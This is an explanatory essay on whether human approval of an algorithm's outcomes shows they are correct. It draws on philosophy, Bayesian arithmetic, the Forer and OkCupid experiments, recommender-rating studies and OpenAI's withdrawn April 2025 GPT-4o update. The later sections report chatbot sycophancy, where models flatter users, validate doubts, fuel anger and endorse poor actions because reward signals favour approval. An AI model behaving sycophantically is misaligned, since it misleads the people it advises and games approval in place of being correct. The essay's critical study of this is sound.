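# Does human approval of an algorithm's outcome show that the outcome is correct?

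## What "approval" and "correct" mean here

Algorithms recommend films, score loan applicants, suggest diagnoses, rank search results and answer questions. The people who receive these outcomes respond by giving star ratings, clicking, continuing to use the service, complaining, appealing or saying that the answer was right. Companies, public bodies and researchers often cite the favourable responses as evidence that an algorithm is accurate or fair, and chatbot developers also use them to train their systems. Whether the responses support that conclusion is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on the philosophical question of what would make an outcome correct.

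Approval here means any positive response people give to an outcome: a high rating, a vote, acceptance, continued use, or a statement that the outcome is right. An outcome is correct if it meets the standard appropriate to it, and that standard varies from case to case. Suppose a streaming service recommends a film to a woman, her bank's scoring model turns down her loan application, and a chatbot suggests that she has a sinus infection after she describes her symptoms.

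The recommendation is correct if the film suits her, even if every critic hated it. The diagnosis is correct if she has a sinus infection, whether or not she finds the news reassuring. It is harder to say whether the loan refusal is correct. The bank's model predicts that she would probably not repay. That prediction may be wrong, but the bank will never find out if it refuses her the loan. Even if the prediction is sound, she can ask whether the bank treats applicants like her as it treats others, and whether a decent lender should refuse people for the reason it had.

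### Four standards, and acceptance

A diagnosis, forecast or factual answer is correct if it is true. Some truths can't be observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a survey of mathematical results about group decisions, distinguishes questions that depend on logical facts (is this argument valid?) from questions that also depend on empirical ones (how warm will the planet be in 2100?).

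A recommendation or match is instead correct if it suits the person. The same survey notes that there may be no fact that makes a judgement of taste correct. This is less of a problem for "this film will suit her" than for "this is a good film", because her own reaction determines whether the film suits her.

Fairness can be formal or perceived. Computer scientists define formal fairness as a mathematical property of a system's outputs. For instance, demographic parity requires that different groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates, and equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups. Social scientists study perceived fairness, which is whether the people affected find the allocation appropriate, the procedure impartial, and the explanation and treatment adequate. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) stress that a system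 can meet its formal requirements and still seem unjust to people. They propose that a fair system must be fair in both senses.

Their framework is at an early theoretical stage, with no data yet to support it, and one part of it is hard to reconcile with the proposal. They hypothesise that people judge fairness against their own picture of how a system works, which they grant is often incomplete or inaccurate. An applicant who wrongly believes that the bank's model uses her postcode will call the refusal unfair because of something the model doesn't do. Lindermayr and colleagues therefore want fairness judgements to be informed and well calibrated, but a judgement can only be calibrated against a standard outside it.

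Perceptions of fairness can still reflect an algorithm's actual fairness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an experiment that simulated the shortlisting of job candidates. Participants perceived the algorithm as fairer when the researchers had built more fairness into it.

Moral rightness is the broadest of the four standards because it concerns what someone ought to do, all things considered. For example, it would be wrong to use a system to help a salesman find the people he can most easily talk into debt, even if the system were accurate and perfectly impartial between groups.

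People often add what sounds like a fifth standard, that an outcome is all right because those affected accept it. Political theorists have long debated this idea under the name of legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when its participants believe in its authority. That belief helps explain why they obey, but it doesn't establish whether the regime has any right to their obedience. The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber that a "power relationship is not legitimate because people believe in its legitimacy". He held that the relationship must be justifiable in terms of their beliefs.

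Acceptance can still matter morally. John Locke held that consent transfers authority to a government, though he did not think consent alone was sufficient. A borrower who agrees to let a model decide may have given the bank the right to use the model, but her agreement does not make the model's prediction about her more accurate.

### Making an outcome correct, or indicating that it is

The classic discussion of how approval relates to correctness is in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro proposes that the holy is whatever all the gods love. Socrates then asks (10a) whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

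Euthyphro does not follow, so Socrates turns to simpler cases. A thing is carried because somebody carries it, and in the same way a thing is beloved because somebody loves it. Euthyphro agrees, and also grants that the gods love holy things because those things are holy. But if holiness explains the love, then holiness cannot consist in being loved. Socrates complains that Euthyphro has mentioned only something that has happened to holiness, and has not yet told him what it is.

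The contemporary philosopher Crispin Wright generalised the puzzle, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out the result. Socrates and Euthyphro both accept that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. They differ over what Wright calls the "order of determination", that is, which side of the "if and only if" explains the other. The general form is:

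x is F if and only if S judges that x is F, under certain conditions.

If F is squareness, a surface's shape determines whether it is F, whatever anyone thinks, and even careful observers in perfect light can be mistaken about it. On Wright's account, redness is different because the judgements of suitable observers determine whether something is red.

Approval of an algorithm's outcome can likewise be constitutive or evidential. Constitutive approval makes the outcome correct, as a viewer's liking for a film makes it a good pick for her. Evidential approval only indicates, more or less reliably, that the outcome is correct on other grounds. The patient's agreement that she has a sinus infection is evidential at most, and would be even if such agreement were never wrong. Socrates and Euthyphro were discussing gods who love exactly what is pious, and Socrates could still ask whether their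 love makes it pious. It is disputed whether approval can make something morally right, and some moral theories hold that a suitable kind of approval does.

Even where approval constitutes correctness, it does so only under certain conditions. In Wright's account, looking red to someone makes a surface red only if that person has normal eyesight and is paying attention, and the surface is in full view and in good light. A viewer who rates a film ten minutes in, while half asleep, does not meet the equivalent conditions.

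Creating good conditions for judging something can also change it. In Wright's example, a red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. Judging its colour soundly requires turning on the light, but when the light comes on, the chameleon turns green. Asking people for ratings carries a similar risk. If the words "picked for you" make a viewer like a film more, her rating no longer measures how well the film would have suited her without them.

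### Raw and informed preference

Even when a person's own preference determines which outcome is correct, someone has to decide which of her preferences counts. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished actual preferences, which people show in what they choose and say, from informed preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Actual preferences have not been corrected for error.

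Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron believes that B is, and B would do nothing for him. Ron's actual preference is for B. His informed preference is for A, because he would want A if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi calls the preference for B mistaken, and the only values this judgment relies on are Ron's own.

Addiction matters more for software, where continued use is often taken as approval. An addict may conclude after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, yet keep taking it. In such a case, Harsanyi goes by the person's judgement rather than his consumption. He also sets aside what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands or a fashionable taste that a person has talked himself into. A log of clicks and hours is not enough to tell any of these from a real liking.

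*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that the reasoning that took Harsanyi from actual to informed preferences leads further, to happiness as what ultimately matters. Harsanyi objects that people want actual love, respect and success, and would not settle for an indistinguishable illusion. The dispute affects how we assess a chatbot that makes its users feel cleverer than they are. The feeling is a benefit if happiness is what counts, but Harsanyi would presumably discount it.

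Informed preference is hard to use as a test because, as Harsanyi says, it is a theoretical construct that nobody can observe. A company can claim that its users would approve if they understood the product better, a critic can claim that they would disapprove, and nobody can settle the disagreement from usage figures. Modest practical substitutes include asking the viewer again after she has finished the film, or telling users how the system produced its result and checking whether they still like it.

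### What one approval is worth

When approval is evidential, its worth is a matter of arithmetic. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives, new evidence multiplies the odds by a single number. For approval the rule reads:

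odds of correctness after approval = odds before × (approval rate for correct outcomes ÷ approval rate for wrong outcomes)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which for a medical test is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Here the denominator is the false approval rate, the share of wrong outcomes that people approve of.

Suppose that half of a system's answers are correct, and that users approve of 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. One approval therefore moves the odds that an answer is correct from 1 to 1 up to 1.5 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to only 60%. The increase is small because users also approve of most wrong answers. If only one in ten of the system's answers were correct, the same approval would raise the probability from 10% to about 14%. If users approved of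 wrong answers as often as correct ones, the ratio would be 1, and their approval would carry no information about whether an answer was correct.

Approval figures alone are not enough to calculate the ratio. The users in the example approve of 75% of all answers, but users who approved of 75% of answers at random would have a ratio of 1. To tell the two groups apart, someone has to establish which answers were correct without relying on the users' approval.

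The same rule applies to disapproval. These users disapprove of 10% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.25. One disapproval therefore moves even odds of being correct to 1 to 4, making the answer 80% likely to be wrong. More than three approvals are needed to offset one disapproval. If ten users judge independently and seven approve, then starting from even odds, the answer is about 79% likely to be wrong, though most people would read the 70% score as a recommendation.

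The asymmetry arises because these users seldom object to a correct answer, which makes their objections informative. It does not hold in general. Loan applicants, for example, may well object to most refusals, including correct ones. If they accepted 40% of correct refusals and 10% of wrong ones, an acceptance would multiply the odds that a refusal was correct by 4, while a complaint would reduce them by only a third.

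### What many approvals are worth

Ten approvals can be stronger evidence than one. If the ten users judge independently, each approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 1.5, which brings them to about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. Independence here means that, once we know whether the answer is correct, one user's approval makes another's no more likely.

People can fail this condition without speaking to each other, because they may all respond to the same feature of the outcome. For example, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people comparing two AI-written answers tend to prefer the one with rich formatting or fake references, whether or not it is correct, and that AI judges do the same. Crowdworkers also flag fewer errors in assertive text.

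Now suppose that polished writing appears in 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and that every user approves of an answer exactly when it is polished. The first approval shows that the answer is polished and brings the probability that it is correct to 60%. The other nine approvals add no information, so the probability stays at 60%. Ten thousand more would not change it either, because a larger sample reduces sampling error but does not correct for a cue that misleads everyone. If users differ a little in how they read the cue, extra approvals help confirm that the answer is polished, and the probability rises gradually towards the same 60% limit.

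Patients make this mistake with diagnoses. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, participants often treated agreement between an AI assessment and their physician as independent confirmation. It may sometimes be, but a chatbot and a doctor may both be relying on the patient's own account of her symptoms, and if she has left out the important one, both are likely to get the diagnosis wrong.

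The best-known argument for trusting large numbers of judges is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It applies when voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct one. The larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right, and this probability approaches certainty as the group grows. A high rating from a large public looks like a majority verdict of this kind.

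The users in the example don't meet the theorem's conditions, even though they judge 65% of answers correctly when right and wrong answers are equally common. Their judgments are independent only given whether the answer is correct, and in that case the theorem requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong in every possible state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's court example, this must hold for each judge both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. It doesn't hold for the users when an answer is wrong, because they reject only 40% of wrong answers.

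If 101 such users judge independently, a majority will almost always approve of a correct answer, and will approve of a wrong one about 98% of the time. Majority approval is then almost no evidence that an answer is correct, and it becomes even weaker evidence as the number of users grows. The exact share of users who approve would still be useful, but only to someone who already knew that it settles near 90% for correct answers and near 60% for wrong ones.

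Shared evidence sets a different limit on a large jury's accuracy. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and that every juror finds it conclusive. In their model, the jurors' votes are independent only given the evidence they all see. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If that probability is 80%, a very large jury will be right about 80% of the time. Adding jurors makes the verdict more likely to match the best possible reading of the evidence, but that reading is wrong when the clue was planted or got there by accident.

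Asking many people can still be useful. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who call the independence of voters "notoriously violated", replaced Condorcet's premises with weaker ones and proved that large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. Their result requires the crowd to face helpful evidence more often than misleading evidence. Whether it does will depend on the kind of outcome people are judging.

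### The questions to put to a case

Shortly before his famous question, Socrates says that people settle disagreements about numbers with arithmetic, and disagreements about size or weight by measuring or using scales. He thinks quarrels about right and wrong make enemies because people have no such way to settle them. Scales provide an independent standard, which is a way to tell whether an outcome is correct without relying on the approval being tested. Measurement specialists have a related notion, criterion validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains as the correlation between a score and an external criterion of the thing it should measure.

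An independent standard can itself consist of human judgement. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* compared laypeople's satisfaction with AI-written answers to patients' questions to clinicians' judgements of the answers' quality. Clinicians make mistakes too, but their assessment can serve as an independent standard because it does not simply repeat the laypeople's satisfaction.

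*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting tests of AI systems, asks how the testers define correctness, how they check it, and how it relates to any ground truth that exists. When the evidence for an algorithm is that people approve of its outcomes, the corresponding questions are these:

- What did people approve of? It may have been the outcome itself, but also its tone, its presentation, or the fact that it went their way.
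- By which standard did anyone judge the outcome correct: truth, fit with the person, fairness or moral rightness?
- What independent standard existed, and did anybody compare the approval with it?

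## OkCupid's false match scores

Long before dating sites existed, psychologists were debating whether approval is evidence of accuracy. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, the American psychologist Bertram Forer (1949) describes a night-club graphologist who wanted to read Forer's handwriting. The graphologist argued that graphology was scientific because clients confirmed the readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could give a reading blindfolded and get the same confirmation.

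He then tried something close to this on his introductory psychology class. Thirty-nine students took Forer's own personality test, the Diagnostic Interest Blank, which covers things like the hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes of one's ideal person. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch was the same list of 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Most of the statements came from a newsstand astrology book. The students sat two seats apart for a quiz, so nobody could see a neighbour's copy.

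Forer asked the 39 students to rate from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. The mean was 4.26, and 34 students gave it a 4 or a 5. The test itself got at least a 4 from 38 students. When Forer asked who thought the test had done a good job, nearly every hand went up. He then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. All the hands went up, and the students began to laugh.

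On average, the students marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves, and many of the statements probably were true. 38 of the 39 students agreed that they were self-critical, as most people sometimes are. Forer calls such a statement universally valid, meaning that it is true of the individual but equally true of everybody else. A student who confirms it therefore provides no evidence that the test can tell one person from another. The students' mistake was to give the test credit for statements like this. Even the harshest rater, who accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, gave the test a 4.

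Forer called asking people whether a description of them is accurate "personal validation". He concluded that it misleads more when people give an overall verdict than when they judge one statement at a time. His students could doubt single statements. Only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, while nine rejected it and 18 could not tell. To validate a test, he wanted clients to confirm predictions that differ from one client to the next. His experiment had no comparison group with genuine, individual sketches, so it doesn't show whether those would have scored higher. The mean rating was already 4.26 out of 5, which left little room for a higher score.

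### A mood meter that ignored the mood

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, used a similar deception. Participants wrote about three events that had affected them emotionally in the past three days. As they typed, a gauge called the E-meter moved, and a caption said an algorithm was measuring how positive or negative their writing was. In fact the gauge moved at random with each word of more than four letters, with a slight drift upwards or downwards. Because short words didn't move it, the algorithm seemed to filter out uninformative ones like "the".

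The median accuracy rating was 5 on a 7-point scale, meaning "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many participants rated the meter accurate as inaccurate. Several had tested it. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and concluded that the algorithm treated family and trust as positive. A gauge that was equally likely to rise or fall would pass that test by chance a quarter of the time. Others excused the meter's errors. One blamed them on not having given it enough to work with. Three wrote as though it could detect their real feelings behind their words, so they might have taken even a reading that contradicted their text as a sign of accuracy.

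Springer and colleagues call the study a small pilot. It had 12 participants, four of whom they recruited through their own connections and used mainly to fix problems with the instructions. The participants' comments are more useful than the median, because they show how someone can check an algorithm and still not notice that its output is random. But the study had no working mood meter to compare with the random one, so it can't show whether people would have rated a working one higher.

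### Telling bad matches that they were good

OkCupid made that comparison with its own product. The dating site calculates a match percentage for each pair of users from their answers to questions. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, a post on the company's blog, co-founder Christian Rudder (2014) describes an attempt to find out whether the percentage works. By the site's internal measures, it did. It correlated with the success of messages, the length of conversations and whether people exchanged contact details. But the users had also seen the percentage, and Rudder suspected that it might work only because the site told them it did.

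The site therefore took pairs with a match score of 30% and told them that it was 90%. It also told some pairs with a score of 90% that theirs was 30%. It then counted how often a first message led to an exchange of four messages, which was its threshold for a real conversation. When the experiment was over, it gave the users their correct percentages. CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* reports these results:

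| | Site displayed 30% | Site displayed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **True score 30%** | 10% | 17% |
| **True score 90%** | 16% | 20% |

With honest labels, good matches had a 20% chance of a conversation and bad matches had 10%. Both the label and the real score contributed to this ten-point gap. Labelling a bad match as good raised its chance from 10% to 17%, a gain of 7 points, and replacing it with a good match under the same label added the other 3. In the opposite order, replacing the bad match with a good one while keeping the bad label adds 6 points, and correcting the label adds 4. The split depends on the order because the label helped bad matches more than good ones, and neither order is the right one. Averaged over the two orders, the label accounts for 5.5 points and the real score for 4.5.

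Rudder concluded that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth", which is a fair description of the 17% and 16% results. But pairs with a higher true score were more likely to have a conversation, whichever number the site displayed.

Among pairs who saw their actual match scores, conversations were twice as common for good matches as for bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. Without the experiment, OkCupid would have had only this comparison, and could have credited its algorithm with the whole difference. Among pairs who all saw 90%, the ratio was only 20 ÷ 17, or about 1.2.

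### What the OkCupid figures leave open

The text of Rudder's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. If each of the four groups had 1,000 first messages, the margin of error on the difference between 17% and 20% would be about 3.4 points, so that difference could have been due to chance. The 7-point effect of the false 90% score would still be clear. With 10,000 messages per group, the margin would fall to about one point, and both differences would be convincing.

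Counting from the first message also means that the groups differ in more than their labels. Bad matches sent more first messages when the site told them that they were good matches. People who wrote despite a 30% label were presumably keener, perhaps because they liked the photograph, than people who wrote because the site recommended the match. Counting conversations per pair would avoid this problem. It would also show a larger effect of the label on bad matches, since the label raised both the number of first messages and the share that led to a conversation.

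Exchanging four messages is far from forming a relationship. In a comment under the post, a user called Jennifer said she had gone on dates with matches above 90% and talked for two hours to people who bored her, hoping things would improve. She objected that the experiment showed that people gave each other a chance because they trusted the site, not that they liked each other.

Other data in Rudder's post support her. OkCupid once ran an app that arranged blind dates, and its users enjoyed the dates more or less regardless of how good-looking their partner was. But on the OkCupid site, the women who used the app were as judgmental about looks as everyone else, so their reactions there were a poor guide to whom they would enjoy meeting.

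The site's personality ratings had a similar weakness, because they mostly reflected approval of the user's photograph. Users once rated each other separately for personality and looks, but for 92% of a sample the two scores were within half a point of each other after only 25 votes. One woman ranked in the 99th percentile for personality with a profile that contained no text. OkCupid later hid the text of some profiles half of the time and found that the text accounted for less than 10% of what people thought of the user.

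The "true" score in the experiment is also OkCupid's own. The results suggest that this score predicts conversations even among pairs shown the same score. They can't show that pairs with a true score of 30% are bad for each other, though Rudder calls them bad matches throughout. An independent test might be whether couples who never saw a score were still together years later.

### How a displayed rating changes the next one

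Film and music services also show people predictions, then use their ratings to judge how good the predictions were. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked users to re-rate films they had rated before. When users saw no prediction, their new ratings were largely consistent with their old ones. When they saw a "prediction" one point above or below their old rating, their new rating tended to move in the same direction.

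Those users had to remember films they had seen. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) asked people for ratings straight after viewing. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched an episode of a sitcom that was new to them. Some first saw an invented system rating of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of five. Those who saw the low rating gave the episode 2.78 stars on average, those who saw the high rating gave it 3.48, and a group that saw no rating gave it 3.22.

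The effect depended on trust. When the researchers said the system was at an early stage of development, the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.7 stars to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports a similar effect for music. A "like" cue from a recommender raised people's ratings of songs they disliked, a "dislike" cue lowered their ratings of songs they liked, and both effects were stronger when they trusted the system.

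Adomavicius and his co-authors showed the number to some participants only after the episode had ended, when it was too late for a high number to put them in a good mood and make them enjoy the episode more. The gap in ratings was still about the same, at 2.88 against 3.43. The researchers infer that the number affects people while they are working out what rating to give. If so, at least some of the shift is an error in reporting their enjoyment.

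In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had moved up or down by as much as 1.5 stars. Ratings moved about 0.35 stars in the same direction for every star the prediction moved. This makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. If its prediction is one star too high and raises the rating by 0.35, the recorded error is 0.65 stars instead of one. Training on those ratings will also build some of the system's errors into its model of users' tastes.

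Displayed recommendations also shift how much people are willing to pay for an item, according to *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the abstract of a talk at the Erasmus Research Institute of Management.

Collecting more ratings does not necessarily correct the problem. *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (Analytis, 2025) models people whose ratings move towards the displayed average, some more than others. Suppose half of an app's users think it deserves five stars and half think it deserves one, so the true mean is 3. If everyone moved the same fraction of the way towards the displayed average, it would still settle at 3. But if the disappointed users move halfway towards it and the enthusiasts ignore it, it settles at about 3.7, however many people vote. In a second version of the model, a person's susceptibility also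 depends on the displayed average. There may then be several values at which the average could settle, and early ratings can determine which one it reaches.

### Ratings before and after use

Approval is much more plausibly decisive when people are judging by taste and have tried what they are rating, because their liking it is then what makes it a good pick for them. A listener who clicks on a recommended song, or rates it from its title and cover, is only predicting how much she will like it.

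In 2005 Bilgic and Mooney tested such forecasts by having people rate books from a recommender's explanation of its choice, and again after reading each book's page on Amazon. People overrated books at first when the explanation consisted of similar readers' ratings. A page about a book is a poor substitute for reading it, so Loepp, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Item Consumption on Assessment of Recommendations in User Studies*, let participants consume the items themselves.

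In the first study, 21 people rated five recommended songs on a five-point scale after seeing only the titles, artists and album covers. They then listened to at least 30 seconds of each song and rated it again. The ratings rose by 0.59 points on average. Each person's average ratings before and after listening correlated at only 0.39, which was not statistically significant with so few people. Some of the rise may have come from rating the same list twice. A separate group who rated the songs only after listening scored them just 0.30 points above the first group's initial ratings, a difference that could be due to chance.

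Short films gave a different result. Another 21 people rated three films based on a newspaper's descriptions, posters and cast lists, then rated them again after watching them. The average rating barely changed, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.60. People seem to have learned more about a film from its description than about a song from its title and album cover. Even so, after watching all three films, 62% chose a different one from their first pick, although some may have done so to avoid watching the same film twice.

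A larger study in the field finds that people forecast their own ratings fairly well. In 2023 and 2024 the film site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they said they had not seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares 551 of these guesses with the ratings the members later gave. The correlation was 0.69, against 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for models the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. When they added the guesses to everything the models used, the mean squared error fell by 26%. A member may know things that her rating history doesn't show, such as that she disliked the trailer or that a friend with similar taste loved the film.

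The comparison used 551 of the 26,020 guesses. People mostly watch films they expect to like, so it leaves out most of the films that members expected to dislike. Making a guess might also influence the later rating, much as a displayed prediction does. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated years earlier and then reported not having seen. A new guess could not have affected an old rating, and the two still had a correlation of 0.67. On these films, which many other people had also rated, the models did at least as well as the members.

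A correlation of 0.69 means that the guesses account for slightly less than half of the variation in later ratings. Asking people what they expect to enjoy therefore helps a recommender, but their answers can't replace ratings from people who have seen the film.

### When liking the outcome is enough

Suppose OkCupid told two people they were a 90% match when its algorithm had calculated 30% from their answers, and ten years later they are happily married. They are a good match, because whether two people suit each other depends on how they get on. But the 90% was still false, because it wasn't the score the algorithm had calculated. Their happiness doesn't show that the algorithm was right either, since it had rated them a poor match.

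The same distinction applies when nobody has lied. If a listener loves every song a music service plays her, her liking makes each song a good pick, but she might have loved random songs from the same genre just as much. To show that the algorithm deserves credit, the service would have to play her both kinds under the same "picked for you" label and find that she preferred the algorithm's choices. Forer similarly asked that personality tests make predictions that differ between clients.

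A rating given after use also may not reflect how much someone liked something, as seems to have happened with the viewers who saw a number only after their episode had ended. If the label makes a listener enjoy a song more, her higher rating is accurate, but if it changes only how many stars she clicks, the rating is wrong, even though liking a song is a matter of taste. The stars are the same in both cases, so it would help to see whether she plays the song again without the label.

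If the label increases her enjoyment, how much that counts depends on whether happiness or informed preference is the right standard. The choice of standard hardly matters for a three-minute song, but it matters more for a partner, since a couple who stay together because of a match score may give up other people they would have liked better.

Ratings given after use cover only what people tried. Another commenter on Rudder's post, Miriam, wrote that she had turned down many men because she trusted the percentages. If one of them would have suited her, there is no rating that could show it.

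## The ChatGPT update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its chatbot ChatGPT that users had liked in a trial. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts support. OpenAI had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it.

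### Training on human feedback

A chatbot begins as a language model trained on a huge amount of writing to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further stages. In the first, the company trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or other models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

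When a model is trained on human feedback, at least some of the scores come from people's reactions. People can't rate every response the model writes during training, so developers usually collect a sample of ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, a standard reward model learns to distinguish responses people chose from those they rejected.

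Whether users like a response is only one of the signals OpenAI uses. Others cover whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

Training can turn users' slight preference for flattery into a chatbot's strong tendency to flatter. Suppose that flattering replies are no more accurate than frank ones, and that users give a thumbs-up to 75% of the flattering replies they rate and 70% of the frank ones. One thumbs-up is almost no evidence that a reply was flattering, because flattering replies are only 1.07 times as likely to get one. But a reward model trained on millions of ratings can learn the difference, and it will then score the chatbot slightly higher whenever it flatters.

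### The April 2025 update

The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of its users. It also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which button a user would press. This would be unusual, because reward models usually learn from pairs of replies instead of single ones.

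OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably made things worse, since user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. That is plausible, but OpenAI reports no test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery that signal caused.

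Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the responses of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no pre-launch test for it.

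OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

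The A/B test was a weak check on the training because both relied on similar evidence. OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies users prefer, and how they use the product. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, a model that has learned to earn them will flatter users and, for the same reason, do well in the A/B test.

The testers' unease was a different kind of evidence, but it was vague. Lambert notes that odd behaviour is common in new models and hard to pin down. A company that held back every version that felt slightly off would probably hold back some good ones, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers' doubts had been wrong before.

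It also gives no figures for the trial. Lambert says the new version may have been a far better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the trial users could have been right about most of their conversations, and an average over all of them would have hidden the failures. OpenAI admits that personal advice had not been a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier.

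OpenAI defends the thumbs data by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This fits the earlier example, in which users seldom objected to correct answers. A thumbs-down is less reliable for personal advice, because someone who learns that she owes her sister an apology may give a good answer a thumbs-down.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before launches and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead.

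### How often chatbots side with the user

The withdrawn update was an extreme case of sycophancy, which was already common in AI models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The study compared the models' answers to about 3,000 requests for personal advice with answers from people. Among answers that took an explicit position, it measured the share that endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

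The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, the human answers endorsed the user 39% of the time. The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title lists rates of 77% to 94% for the individual models, with an average of about 87%, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. The Decoder, a news site, gives the gap as 38 to 55 points, depending on the model.

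These rates exclude answers that were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication, because annotators could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. Those answers made up more than half of each model's total and 69% of the human total. Calculated from the preprint's counts as a share of all answers, explicit endorsements made up 19% of GPT-4o's answers and 12% of the humans', a much smaller gap than the one between the original rates. The difference in explicit disapproval was larger. Humans disapproved in 19% of their answers, GPT-4o in only 2%, and no model in more than about 7%.

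The human answers came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit comments. Friends might well be gentler than columnists or Reddit commenters, so the comparison doesn't show that chatbots flatter people more than their friends do.

A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case. One poster, for example, had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the top Reddit commenter explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

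On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. Even if they had also sided with every poster the community cleared, a chatbot's verdict of "not in the wrong" would only have doubled the odds that the community agreed.

The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, using a version of GPT-4o from before the April update. GPT-5, the newest model they tested, was not clearly better. It endorsed users in 91% of the advice answers that took a position, the same as GPT-4o. But on a third set of prompts, which described potentially harmful actions such as forging a signature, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the action in about 4% of all its replies, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

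### Higher ratings for worse advice

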